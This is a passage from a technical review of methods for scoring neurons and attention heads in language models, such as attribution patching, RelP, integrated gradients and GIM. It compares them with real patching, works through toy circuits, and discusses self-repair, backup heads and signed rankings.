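The important difference is in attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the AH-rule as an option but did not use it for any model they tested. Their scores therefore include a neuron's influence on where later heads attend, which Arora and colleagues' scores leave out. By Ali and colleagues' proof, this also means their scores do not strictly satisfy conservation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' correlations with real patching are evidence for the version with ordinary attention gradients, but not necessarily for the version with frozen attention weights.

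Li and Subramani follow Arora and colleagues' rules but compute the coefficients on the counterfactual prompt, so they estimate denoising. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compute them on the original prompt and estimate noising.

### From total to direct effects

Like an ordinary gradient, the coefficient ρ includes every path that the rules don't block, so the score estimates a total effect. To estimate a direct effect, Arora and colleagues add stop-gradients to the later MLPs. The backward pass then treats those MLPs' outputs as constants, so only the residual stream and attention heads can carry the neuron's influence.

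In the earlier example, neuron A adds 2 to the target, and a later neuron B subtracts 1.5 in response. If nothing else affects the target, its value is 0.5.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later MLPs open (total effect) | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Later MLPs blocked (direct effect) | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Total scores satisfy conservation within each layer. At A's layer, A has the whole 0.5. At B's layer, B has −1.5 and the residual stream, which still carries A's output, has 2. Adding A's and B's total scores would count B's response twice. Direct scores can be added across layers, and those of all the embeddings, neurons and biases sum to the logit. This is because freezing the attention weights and divisors and blocking the later MLPs makes the final logits a linear function of what these sources write to the residual stream.

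If we also block attention, only the residual stream remains, and a zero baseline brings us back to direct logit attribution.

Arora and colleagues use the blocked version to score connections between neurons. They first multiply the source neuron's activation by the edited gradient of the receiving neuron's activation, which estimates how much the source contributes to the receiver. They then convert this into a contribution to the target:

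flow = (source's contribution to the receiver / receiver's activation) × receiver's score

Dividing by the receiver's activation gives the flow the correct sign even when that activation is negative. If the receiver has an activation of −2 and a score of +3, a source that contributes −1 supplies half of the activation, so its flow is half of the score, or +1.5. The source supports the target by making the receiver's activation more negative.

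They compared this version with one that left the intermediate MLPs open, using sentences that test subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the connections with the largest scores, removed the rest, and measured how much of the logit difference remained. Blocking the MLPs gave better circuits at every size, and about 100,000 connections preserved over 80% of the difference. A plausible reason is that when the MLPs are open, a connection's score also includes effects that pass through other neurons, whose own connections are already in the circuit.

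## How closely do the fast scores match real patching?

RelP estimates the effect of a patch, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and ordinary attribution patching with real patches. They built 100 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts, where the two prompts in each pair differ only in that the giver and the recipient swap names. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs in eight models, and measured the effect on the difference between the two names' logits. They computed the Pearson correlation between the real effects and each method's estimates, which is 1 if the estimates and effects lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

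In the table, the first number in each cell is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
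| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

RelP correlated more strongly with real patching than attribution patching did in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching did slightly better. For attention outputs, attribution patching already reached a correlation of at least 0.879 in six of the eight models, which left little room for improvement. The biggest gap was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching scores had almost no linear relationship with the real effects.

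RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the study. Even after the best possible rescaling, its estimates would account for only 30–39% of the variation in the real effects. Size may be the cause, but one 7-billion-parameter model isn't enough to tell. Gated MLPs can't fully explain the result, since Qwen2-0.5B also has them and RelP reached at least 0.922 there.

### What the correlations leave out

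These results do not test the scores of individual neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over each component's hidden dimensions, so each MLP score estimates the effect of patching the MLP's whole output. That sum can be accurate even when the scores for individual neurons are wrong. For example, if two neurons have real effects of 3 and −1 and both are estimated at 1, the real and estimated effects each sum to 2, but the first estimate is too small and the second has the wrong sign.

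RelP's advantage may also be smaller for single neurons. In GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no gated MLPs, the study's version of RelP changed the backward pass only at the normalisation layers and activation functions. Freezing the normalisation divisor helps mainly with large patches, such as a whole MLP output. For small patches, such as a single neuron, the ordinary gradient is better, according to the analysis by Kramár and colleagues.

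Pearson correlation has limits of its own, because a few large values can dominate it. Here are made-up effects and estimates for six neurons:

| Neuron | Real effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| F | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The correlation is 0.98, but it falls to −0.16 without neuron A. A researcher who used the estimates to pick the top three neurons would choose A, E and D instead of A, B and C, and the estimates for C and F have the wrong sign.

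A few large errors can also make a method look worse than it is. Nanda found that attribution patching failed on the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small but worked well on the others, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' plots show the same weakness in the first block. The correlation of 0.195 for this model's MLP outputs may therefore be a poor guide to the method's accuracy on the other eleven blocks.

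Even a perfect correlation doesn't guarantee the right signs, because adding a constant to every estimate leaves the correlation unchanged. If the real effects are 3, 1 and −1 and the estimates are 5, 3 and 1, the correlation is 1, but the last estimate has the wrong sign.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching, layer by layer, in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the Pearson correlation was 0.946 and the rank correlation was 0.972. In π0.5, attribution patching got the sign wrong when the researchers changed the direction in the instruction. The real effect was negative, but attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change. For the other types, the estimates were reasonable in early layers and increasingly too small in later ones.

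### Finding the top neurons in Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tested individual neurons in four Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate component. In one prompt pair, the model had to name the country that Barcelona or Beijing is in. Another pair consisted of two unrelated passages of text, to check whether attribution patching works well only when the prompts differ in one neat detail. They also used 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an", such as "a boat" and "an apple".

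They judged the estimates by how much compute it took to find the neurons with the largest real effects. They sorted the neurons by the size of the estimate and patched them one by one from the top of the list. The compute for the top K neurons is the number of forward passes needed to reach all of them, plus the compute used for the estimates. If the three most important neurons are in places 1, 2 and 50 on the estimated list, finding all three takes 50 patches, whereas a perfect list would need only 3.

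They summarised the costs in one number, a geometric mean over K with weights of 1/K. This gives the top ten neurons about as much influence on the result as the next ninety.

They compared attribution patching with methods that use only real patches. The simplest method patches neurons in random order. Another patches whole blocks of neurons, then searches the blocks with the largest effects. A third patches random subsets and estimates each neuron's effect from the averages. Attribution patching outperformed all of them and was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages. GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass for each layer to correct for cancellation, reduced the number of important neurons that were ranked too low. The compute needed to find only 90% of the top neurons showed that these neurons were a small minority.

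This is good evidence that attribution patching can produce a shortlist of neurons for real patching, but weaker evidence that it can rank them by signed effect. Kramár and colleagues ranked neurons by the magnitude of their effects, so a neuron with a real effect of +2 and an estimate of −2 would count as a success. They also did not report how close the estimated sizes were to the real ones, or how many unimportant neurons the estimates ranked too high. These omissions matter if the estimates are the final result, but not much if a researcher patches every neuron on the shortlist.

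The direction of patching may matter too. For attention components on John-and-Mary prompts in Pythia-12B, the estimates were notably worse at predicting denoising than noising. Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

Averaging the signed effects over prompts creates a further problem, even with real patches. Kramár and colleagues measured how much positive and negative effects cancel across a set of prompts:

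cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of the effects| / sum of their absolute values

A component with effects of +3 and −1 on two prompts has a ratio of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Effects often cancelled in this way on the John-and-Mary prompts, so a component can matter on most of them and still have a small average effect.

### How large could a missed neuron be?

The statistical check that Kramár and colleagues propose puts a limit on how important a neuron missing from the shortlist could be. They set aside the 1,024 components with the largest estimates and patched random subsets of the rest. In the methods that rely on random subsets, each component had a 1% or 3% chance of being in a subset. For each neuron, they then calculated

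estimated effect = average effect of subsets with the neuron − average effect of subsets without it

If effects simply add up, the other neurons' contributions cancel on average, and what remains is the effect of this one. To test whether its real effect could be as large as some threshold θ, they computed

t = (θ − |estimated effect|) / standard error

A large t means the true effect is unlikely to be θ or more. For example, if a neuron has an estimated effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, a threshold θ of 0.05 gives t = 3. With many samples, t must be at least 2.33 for 99% confidence, so the upper bound for this neuron is 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.01, or about 0.043. The bound for the whole set is the highest bound for any neuron in it.

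In one test on a single prompt pair, the bound came close to the largest missed effect fairly early in the sampling. In another test, over a set of prompts with no large missed effect, the bound kept falling as the number of samples grew. The second test also took much less compute per prompt pair, because each random subset can use a different pair.

The main weakness is the assumption that effects add up. If neurons interact in pairs, the error in a neuron's estimated effect is the chance of inclusion times the sum of its interactions with all the others. With a 1% chance and interactions that sum to 5, the error is 0.05, which exceeds the bound in the example. A lower chance of inclusion reduces this error, but each neuron appears in fewer subsets.

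Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the difference between the two averages, which discards its sign. Keeping the sign could give signed estimates from real patches, although a neuron needs many samples before the sign of a small effect is clear.

A test that takes less compute checks whether a method finds neurons already known to be important. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues took lists of layer 18 neurons that earlier work had causally linked to the answers in several tasks, and counted how many each method placed in its top k. Their own method, which learns its scores by training, did at least as well as integrated gradients under some settings. But when they reduced a small constant in the training algorithm from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸, it did no better than chance. Recall tests ignore signs, and they can lower a method's score for finding an important neuron that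 is missing from the list.

### How large are the errors?

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors that Kramár and colleagues left aside. Zhang and Wang took the five attention heads with the largest real effects on each task and computed the average error of the estimated effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. They measured effects on the log probability of the right token.

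| Task | Models | Error of attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| John-and-Mary prompts | 5 | 15–22% |
| Completing a date with a later year | 4 | 7–44% |
| Recalling facts | 5 | 42–69% |

The task may not be the only reason for these differences. Zhang and Wang swapped names in the John-and-Mary prompts, but in the other two tasks they replaced one token with a random one.

They also used Kendall's τ to check how well the estimates ranked the components. τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, and it ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so between 68% and 86% of pairs were in the right order.

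In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 has the seventh-largest real effect on the John-and-Mary task, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Zhang and Wang used a cutoff of 20 heads, the size of the known circuit, so the estimates would have left this one out. They still found 95% of the right heads.

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. For a single neuron with activation a, replacement b, gradient g and curvature h, the corrected estimate is

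effect ≈ (a − b) × g − ½ × (a − b)² × h

This moved the head from 27th place to 12th. The size of the correction relative to the original estimate also serves as a warning:

reliability score = |½ × (a − b)² × h| / |(a − b) × g|

If the first-order estimate is +2 and the correction is −3, the score is 1.5 and the corrected effect is −1. A score above 1 means the correction is large enough to reverse the estimate's sign, but it does so only if the two have opposite signs.

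Zhang and Wang flagged every component with a score above 0.3 among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The flagged components included 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. But 40% of all components were flagged, and only 36% of those had such a large error.

Their most useful result for neurons is that the correction reduced the error by 56–67% when the activation was measured before the nonlinearity, but by only 2–7% when it was measured after. They attribute the small gain to the target being almost linear in the activation after the nonlinearity. This supports scoring neurons there, as Kramár and colleagues do. However, the small gain doesn't prove that the original estimates were accurate, since a second-order correction can't remove errors from higher-order terms.

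The comparison also qualifies Zhang and Wang's main claim, that most of the error comes from how later layers respond rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. The later layers are the same in both cases, so much of the error that the correction can fix for neurons seems to come from the neurons' own nonlinearity.

Correcting every neuron this way would make little sense. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the simplest version, whereas patching the head directly gives the exact effect in a single forward pass. The correction takes less compute than applying integrated gradients to one head at a time, but more than direct patching.

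### One component at a time, or several together?

All of these comparisons use the effect of patching one component as the correct answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that patching one component at a time underestimates the importance of components that can replace one another. In one of its examples, two tokens contain the same information and an attention head attends to both, so lowering the raw score of one only shifts attention to the other.

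Suppose the raw scores of three tokens are 4, 4 and 0. Either of the first two tokens would add 1 to the target if it received all the attention, and the third would add nothing.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Effect of setting the first raw score to zero | 0.009 |
| Effect of setting the second raw score to zero | 0.009 |
| Effect of setting both to zero | 0.324 |
| Sum of the two gradient estimates | 0.036 |
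| The same sum with flattened attention weights | 0.237 |

The last row uses the main idea of their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications). In the backward pass, GIM divides the raw scores by 2 before the softmax, which spreads the attention more evenly. The third token then gets enough weight for the gradient to reflect the effect of moving attention there. GIM also freezes the normalisation divisor and halves the gradient through products, including the query-key product.

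Edin and colleagues found this kind of redundancy on every input in seven language models, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 cases per input. In these cases, they removed the two largest raw scores separately and then together. Removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, and the flattened gradient predicted this joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did.

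Zhang and Wang then tested GIM against patches of single heads, and it did significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, GIM's error was 55% and attribution patching's was 18%. The two results are compatible because GIM is designed to predict the effect of changing several interacting components together, and Zhang and Wang changed one at a time.

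Which effect to estimate depends on whether the change being studied would alter all of the redundant scores. A neuron in an early layer might affect one or both of the raw scores in the example. GIM always treats it as affecting both, an assumption that Edin and colleagues call naive. They have no way yet to tell the two cases apart, and they did not test individual neurons.

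## Why do the methods disagree, even about the sign?

GIM predicted the effects of joint changes well but those of patching single heads badly, so its measured accuracy depended on which intervention it was compared against. Two methods can disagree because one estimates its quantity inaccurately or because they measure different quantities. These causes are hard to separate in a real model, so it helps to start with circuits small enough to work out by hand.

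### Three circuits of two neurons

In each circuit below, the target depends only on two neurons. The baseline is zero. Each cell lists the scores in the order the neurons appear in the formula.

| Method | g × u, with g = 2 and u = 3 | 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), with a = b = 1 | ReLU(a − b), with a = 2 and b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the target | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablating one neuron at a time | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
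| IG-activations, one neuron at a time | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Gradient times activation | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Relevance propagation with the half rule | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, both neurons together | 3, 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Ablating both neurons together | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The first circuit, the familiar product, shows the effect of interaction. Removing either neuron lowers the output by the full 6, while relevance propagation and joint integration give each neuron a share of 3. None of these scores contains an approximation error. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe the half rule as a way to avoid "spurious doubling", but the doubling is spurious only if the scores are meant to be shares. For a researcher who plans to ablate one of the neurons, the right prediction is 6, twice the share that the other two methods assign.

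In the second circuit, the neurons are redundant, like the inputs of the OR gate. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of ablating either one alone. A researcher who checked the gradient's top-ranked neurons by patching them one at a time would find no mistake, but would still miss both of these neurons. Joint integration gives each a score of 0.5 because it starts from a state in which neither is active. Relevance propagation conserves the total but also misses both neurons, because the ReLU is off and the whole target of 1 goes to the constant in the formula, as it would to a bias in a real model.

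The third circuit contains hidden inhibition. Neuron b keeps the ReLU off, and ablating b would raise the target from 0 to 2. The gradient for b is zero because the ReLU is flat at its current input of −1. Zero is wrong as an estimate of the effect of ablating b, and integrating the gradient as b alone moves between its ablated and actual values corrects it. For a method that divides the target's value among the neurons, zero is defensible because the target is 0. In a signed ranking, however, a score of zero would place b, the neuron that suppresses the output most, in the middle of the list with neurons that have no effect.

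With a smooth activation function, the same circuit can produce scores with opposite signs. If we replace the ReLU with SiLU, the target is −0.27 and the scores become:

| Method | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one neuron at a time | −0.13 | −2.03 |
| Gradient times activation | +0.14 | −0.22 |
| Relevance propagation | +0.54 | −0.81 |

SiLU reaches its minimum at an input of about −1.28. Removing a moves the input from −1 to −3, past this minimum, and raises the target from −0.27 to −0.14, so a has a small negative removal effect. The gradient gives the wrong sign because it reflects only the upward slope at −1. Relevance propagation also gives a positive score, but for a different reason. It divides the −0.27 between a, which raises the input, and b, which lowers it by more, so that the two scores add up to the target.

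### Heads that oppose the answer

Researchers have documented most of these effects in attention heads, especially on the John-and-Mary task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced GPT-2 Small's performance on this task to a circuit of 26 heads. Three of them, which they call name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. They used path patching to replace each head's contribution to the logits with its value on a prompt with three unrelated names. The logit difference dropped sharply when they patched the name movers, but rose sharply when they patched two other heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11. These two heads work like name movers in reverse, lowering the logit of whichever name they attend to.

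Wang and colleagues checked this by computing what each head would write if it attended to a single name. For the name movers, that name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time. When the sign of the output was reversed, the figure was 98% for the two negative heads and 12% for an average head.

A search that keeps only positive scores would leave these heads out, and a simple test might not show that they were missing. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit without the negative heads or the backup heads described below. It came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference of 3.56, while their full circuit fell short by 0.46. The smaller circuit's weakness appeared only when they knocked out more heads in both the circuit and the model, and the model kept much more of its logit difference than the circuit did.

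A head that lowers the right answer's logit may still improve the model. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what head 7 in layer 10 does on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

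The head's score therefore depends on whether the repeated word is the right one. In the John-and-Mary task it always is, so the head scores negative on every prompt. In the other example, the same behaviour gives the head a positive score if the target is the log probability of "war". McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression lowers GPT-2 Small's average prediction error. They also replaced what the head does with its average, first entirely and then with copy suppression left intact. Leaving copy suppression intact made the change in the model's predictions 76.9% smaller, so the mechanism accounts for most of the head's effect on those predictions.

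### How later components make up for a loss

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They called the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout backup name movers. Four of these closely resembled name movers even before the knockout, while the other four had attended to the names in different ways. In a ranking based on knocking out the name movers, the three heads that normally copy the answer would appear to hardly matter.

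Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as the difference between what a component contributes to the output itself and what the model loses without it. In the sign convention used here,

self-repair = direct effect − total effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is self-repair. Later components can also perform worse after an ablation, which makes the difference negative. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage.

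Self-repair can come from backup heads, but also from a later component that stops opposing the answer. The negative heads suppress a name because the name movers predict it, so without the name movers there is less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total improvement.

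In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found both kinds of compensation in a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of whole attention layers with values from other prompts. When they did this in the middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of this response closely followed the size of the loss. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, a linear fit explained 92% of the variation in the response. After ablations in earlier layers, later attention layers contributed more of the repair. After ablations at layer 23, almost all of the repair came from MLPs that normally lowered the top prediction's logit and now lowered it less.

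Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, caused GPT-2 Small to develop backup components. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because the Chinchilla model also has backups and was trained without it.

These experiments used two narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues removed entire layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1b, and still found self-repair in the later layers of several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without a head that had been supporting the right answer.

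They also ablated a head just before the last MLP block of Pythia-160M and looked for the neuron that compensated most for the loss. On most of the tokens they examined, this neuron pushed against the correct token before the ablation and pushed less afterward, although the block as a whole usually pushed toward it. A few neurons can make up for much of the loss. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect.

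But the neurons responsible for the repair change with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last block change slightly in ways that largely cancel. A list of "repair neurons" from one prompt would therefore poorly predict which neurons do the repair on another.

### Repair by normalisation

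Some self-repair needs no later head or neuron, because removing a component also changes the final normalisation. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

new logit = (S / S′) × (old logit − direct effect)

Suppose the old logit is 15 and a head directly contributes 0.2 of it. If removing the head makes S / S′ equal to 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × 14.8, or about 15.10. The head's direct effect is +0.2, but its total effect is about −0.10, because dividing by the smaller S′ scales up the remaining contributions.

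Rushing and Nanda suggest that the divisor tends to shrink because a head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of tokens with values from other text, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. Each layer's attention and MLP blocks work in parallel in this model, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. Backup heads or suppression therefore can't have caused the reversal.

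Across models and layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough indication because they had to cap single-token percentages at 0 and 100 to get a usable average. Relevance propagation can also give a component a different sign from the ordinary gradient, because it freezes the normalisation divisor.

### Which kinds of repair can a gradient detect?

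Suppressors and backups can make up for the same loss but have opposite effects on gradient estimates. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 and adds 1 to the target directly. In one circuit, a later suppressor subtracts 0.8 × A. In the other, a later backup neuron adds ReLU(0.8 − A), so it stays off unless A falls below 0.8.

| | With a suppressor | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Target with A | 0.2 | 1 |
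| Target without A | 0 | 0.8 |
| Direct effect of A | 1 | 1 |
| Total effect of A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times activation for A | 0.2 | 1 |

The suppressor responds to every small change in A, so the gradient includes its response. The backup doesn't respond until A has fallen by 0.2, so the gradient gives A full credit. RelP gives the same two scores as the gradient here, but if we block the later MLPs, it gives 1 in both circuits. Integrating over A's own path gives 0.2 in both.

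A stronger response can reverse the sign of the total effect. If the backup neuron adds 1.5 × ReLU(0.8 − A), removing A raises the target from 1 to 1.2. The total effect is then −0.2, while the direct effect and the gradient estimate are both +1. If the suppressor instead subtracts 1.2 × A, the total effect and the gradient estimate are both −0.2, while the direct effect is still +1.

A disagreement between the direct effect and ablation therefore shows that later components respond, but not how. If the gradient agrees with the direct effect, they probably start responding only when the change is large. If it agrees with ablation, they are already responding in the normal run. On real models, this comparison is only a clue, because other nonlinearities also distort the gradient.

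Rushing and Nanda offer some reassurance to researchers who only want to know which components belong in a circuit. Importance is very unevenly distributed, so a component that loses half of its measured effect to self-repair usually still stands out. Signed rankings are more sensitive to self-repair. Two neurons with equal direct effects will rank differently if later layers compensate for only one of them, and when compensation is nearly complete, a small error determines the measured sign. We don't know how often this happens to neurons, because the experiments ablated only heads and layers and measured neurons only for their response to those ablations.

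### Corrections without any ablation

Later work suggests that layers also undo each other's output without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average was about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern was absent early in training and developed later. The MLPs seem to do most of the correcting, since their outputs oppose those of both the attention block and the MLP block before them.

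Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the earlier layer's contribution to test whether the later layer was responding to it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. In some layers, mostly early ones, removing the contribution made the next layer write in its direction instead. A layer that partly cancels its predecessor in a normal run can therefore partly replace it after an ablation. They caution that such a large change puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, and that the replacement may come from a separate mechanism.

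The correction is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the later layer by a linear map and found directions in which its response is a multiple λ of whatever the earlier layer wrote:

net contribution = (1 + λ) × original contribution

Among the directions that mattered most to the earlier layer's output, the values of λ clustered around −1 and 0.5. If a neuron writes +2 along a direction, its net contribution after the next layer is 0 when λ = −1 and +3 when λ = 0.5.

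Scores that block the paths through later MLPs leave out most of the correction, so they may credit a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B with a contribution that the next layer erases. But Patrawala and colleagues compared whole layers and didn't measure effects on any particular logit, so their results don't show how many neurons would change sign. This mechanism also can't explain all self-repair, because they didn't find it in GPT-2, the family in which Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads.

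### Shares or effects of removal?

If later components respond to an ablation, it's not obvious whether the direct effect or the total effect better describes the neuron. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for.

One argument for additive shares is that they count every part of the output once, unlike the removal effects in the first of the three circuits. A researcher can add up a group's shares and say that the group supplies, for example, 40% of the target. Arora and colleagues select neurons with a threshold of 0.5% of the target, which has a clear meaning only if the scores can be added in this way. Shares also describe the run that took place, so a backup that stayed off can't reduce them.

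The best reply is that many different divisions add up to the right total, and no experiment can decide between them. For a target of (a × b) × c, the half rule first gives half to c and half to the product in brackets, which leaves a quarter each for a and b. Integrating all three neurons together gives each a third. In the circuit with hidden inhibition, joint integration gave both neurons zero. We could instead switch the neurons on one at a time and average over the two possible orders. If a comes first, it raises the target by 2 and b then lowers it by 2. If b comes first, neither changes anything. The averages are +1 for a and −1 for b, which also add up to the target of zero.

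The effect of removing a neuron doesn't depend on how we divide the target, and it is the relevant measure for anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour by changing one neuron. Measuring it also reveals inhibitors that an additive method can miss, such as neuron b in the third circuit.

But ablations can overlook the components that produced the answer, as the 5% drop without the name movers illustrates. An ablation measures what the rest of the model does without the ablated component, and the rest may include components that were idle in the normal run. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for the output lies with the layer that produced it or with the circuits that would have compensated for its removal. They suggest looking to theories of actual causality, which deal with what caused a particular outcome. One approach is to hold some other parts at their values from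 the normal run. In the backup circuit above, we would keep the backup off while removing A, and the target would then fall by the full 1.

Removing redundant neurons together can account for redundancy in removal effects. This works for a few candidates, but Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion possible pairs of neurons at a single token position, and redundancy may involve more than two neurons. Measuring direct effects as well would reveal some of the neurons that self-repair hides. Kramár and colleagues point out that direct effects are easy to compute for every component, although they miss neurons that work only through others.

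Some methods measure a component's share of the target, and others measure the effect of removing it. In the backup circuit, A supplies all of the target, but removing it lowers the target by only 0.2. A researcher tracing where the answer came from should use A's share, and one hoping to suppress the answer by ablating A should use the effect of removing it.

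## Does a ranking hold up on new prompts, other tasks and direct tests?

A ranking can be accurate on the prompts that produced it but a poor guide to other prompts. To test this, researchers ablate, swap or rescale top-ranked neurons on text that wasn't used in the scoring. Yao and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in pythia-1b, using neurons ranked by signed RelP scores.

### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

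In prompts such as "The guard near the doctors", the model has to produce a verb that agrees with the first noun, not the second. Yao and colleagues tested the model on 192 new sentence pairs with the same structure. Their target was the agreement gap, the log of the ratio between the right verb's probability and the wrong one's, which averaged 3.48. They use this gap in two tests. If the model depends on a set of components, replacing their activations with averages should bring the gap to zero. If the components carry all the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, replacing their activations with those from the paired sentence, whose subject has the other number, should change the gap from 3.48 to −3.48.

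necessity = (gap before − gap after mean ablation) / gap before

sufficiency = (gap before − gap after the swap) / (gap before − gap on the paired sentence)

The circuit they tested came only partly from the ranking. They started with neurons that had high RelP scores and added a few by hand, using a separate method that looks for neurons whose output vectors point along a direction linked to grammatical number. They then removed the three of these 21 candidates that made the least difference. Ten of the remaining 18 neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and the other eight at the last token, in layers 14 and 15. Head 7 in layer 13 connects the two groups by copying information from the subject to the last token. Yao and colleagues found this head by ablating and swapping heads one at a time, without RelP.

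| Components replaced | Gap after mean ablation | Necessity | Gap after swap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| The head and the 18 neurons | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| The head and all 114,688 neurons in the same layers and positions | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |

The 18 neurons do almost as well as the full set of 114,688. Yao and colleagues also kept the circuit unchanged and replaced the values of all the other neurons in those layers and positions with their values from random sentences. The gap hardly changed, even when the subject of the random sentence had the opposite grammatical number (3.54, compared with 3.48).

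However, the head alone accounts for most of the effect. The neurons raise necessity by 11 percentage points and sufficiency by 15. They may contribute more than this, since the neurons at the subject act largely through the head and the two effects overlap. Even so, the table is better evidence for the circuit as a whole than for the ranking of its neurons.

The evidence about signs is more direct. Three of the eight neurons at the last token promote the correct verb, and five oppose it. Mean-ablating any one of those five widened the gap by 2.7% to 7.0%, and mean-ablating all five together widened it by 24.7%. A circuit made only of neurons with positive scores would have left out these five.

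### How stable was the ranking?

The top of the ranking barely depended on the method. A zero baseline and a counterfactual baseline gave the same top 50, as the first section described. Integrated gradients, with eight steps between a neuron's counterfactual and original activations, shared 44 of its top 50 with RelP. All 18 circuit neurons were in the top 35 under both methods. The rankings presumably use the absolute score, because the five opposing neurons should have negative scores and would otherwise be near the bottom.

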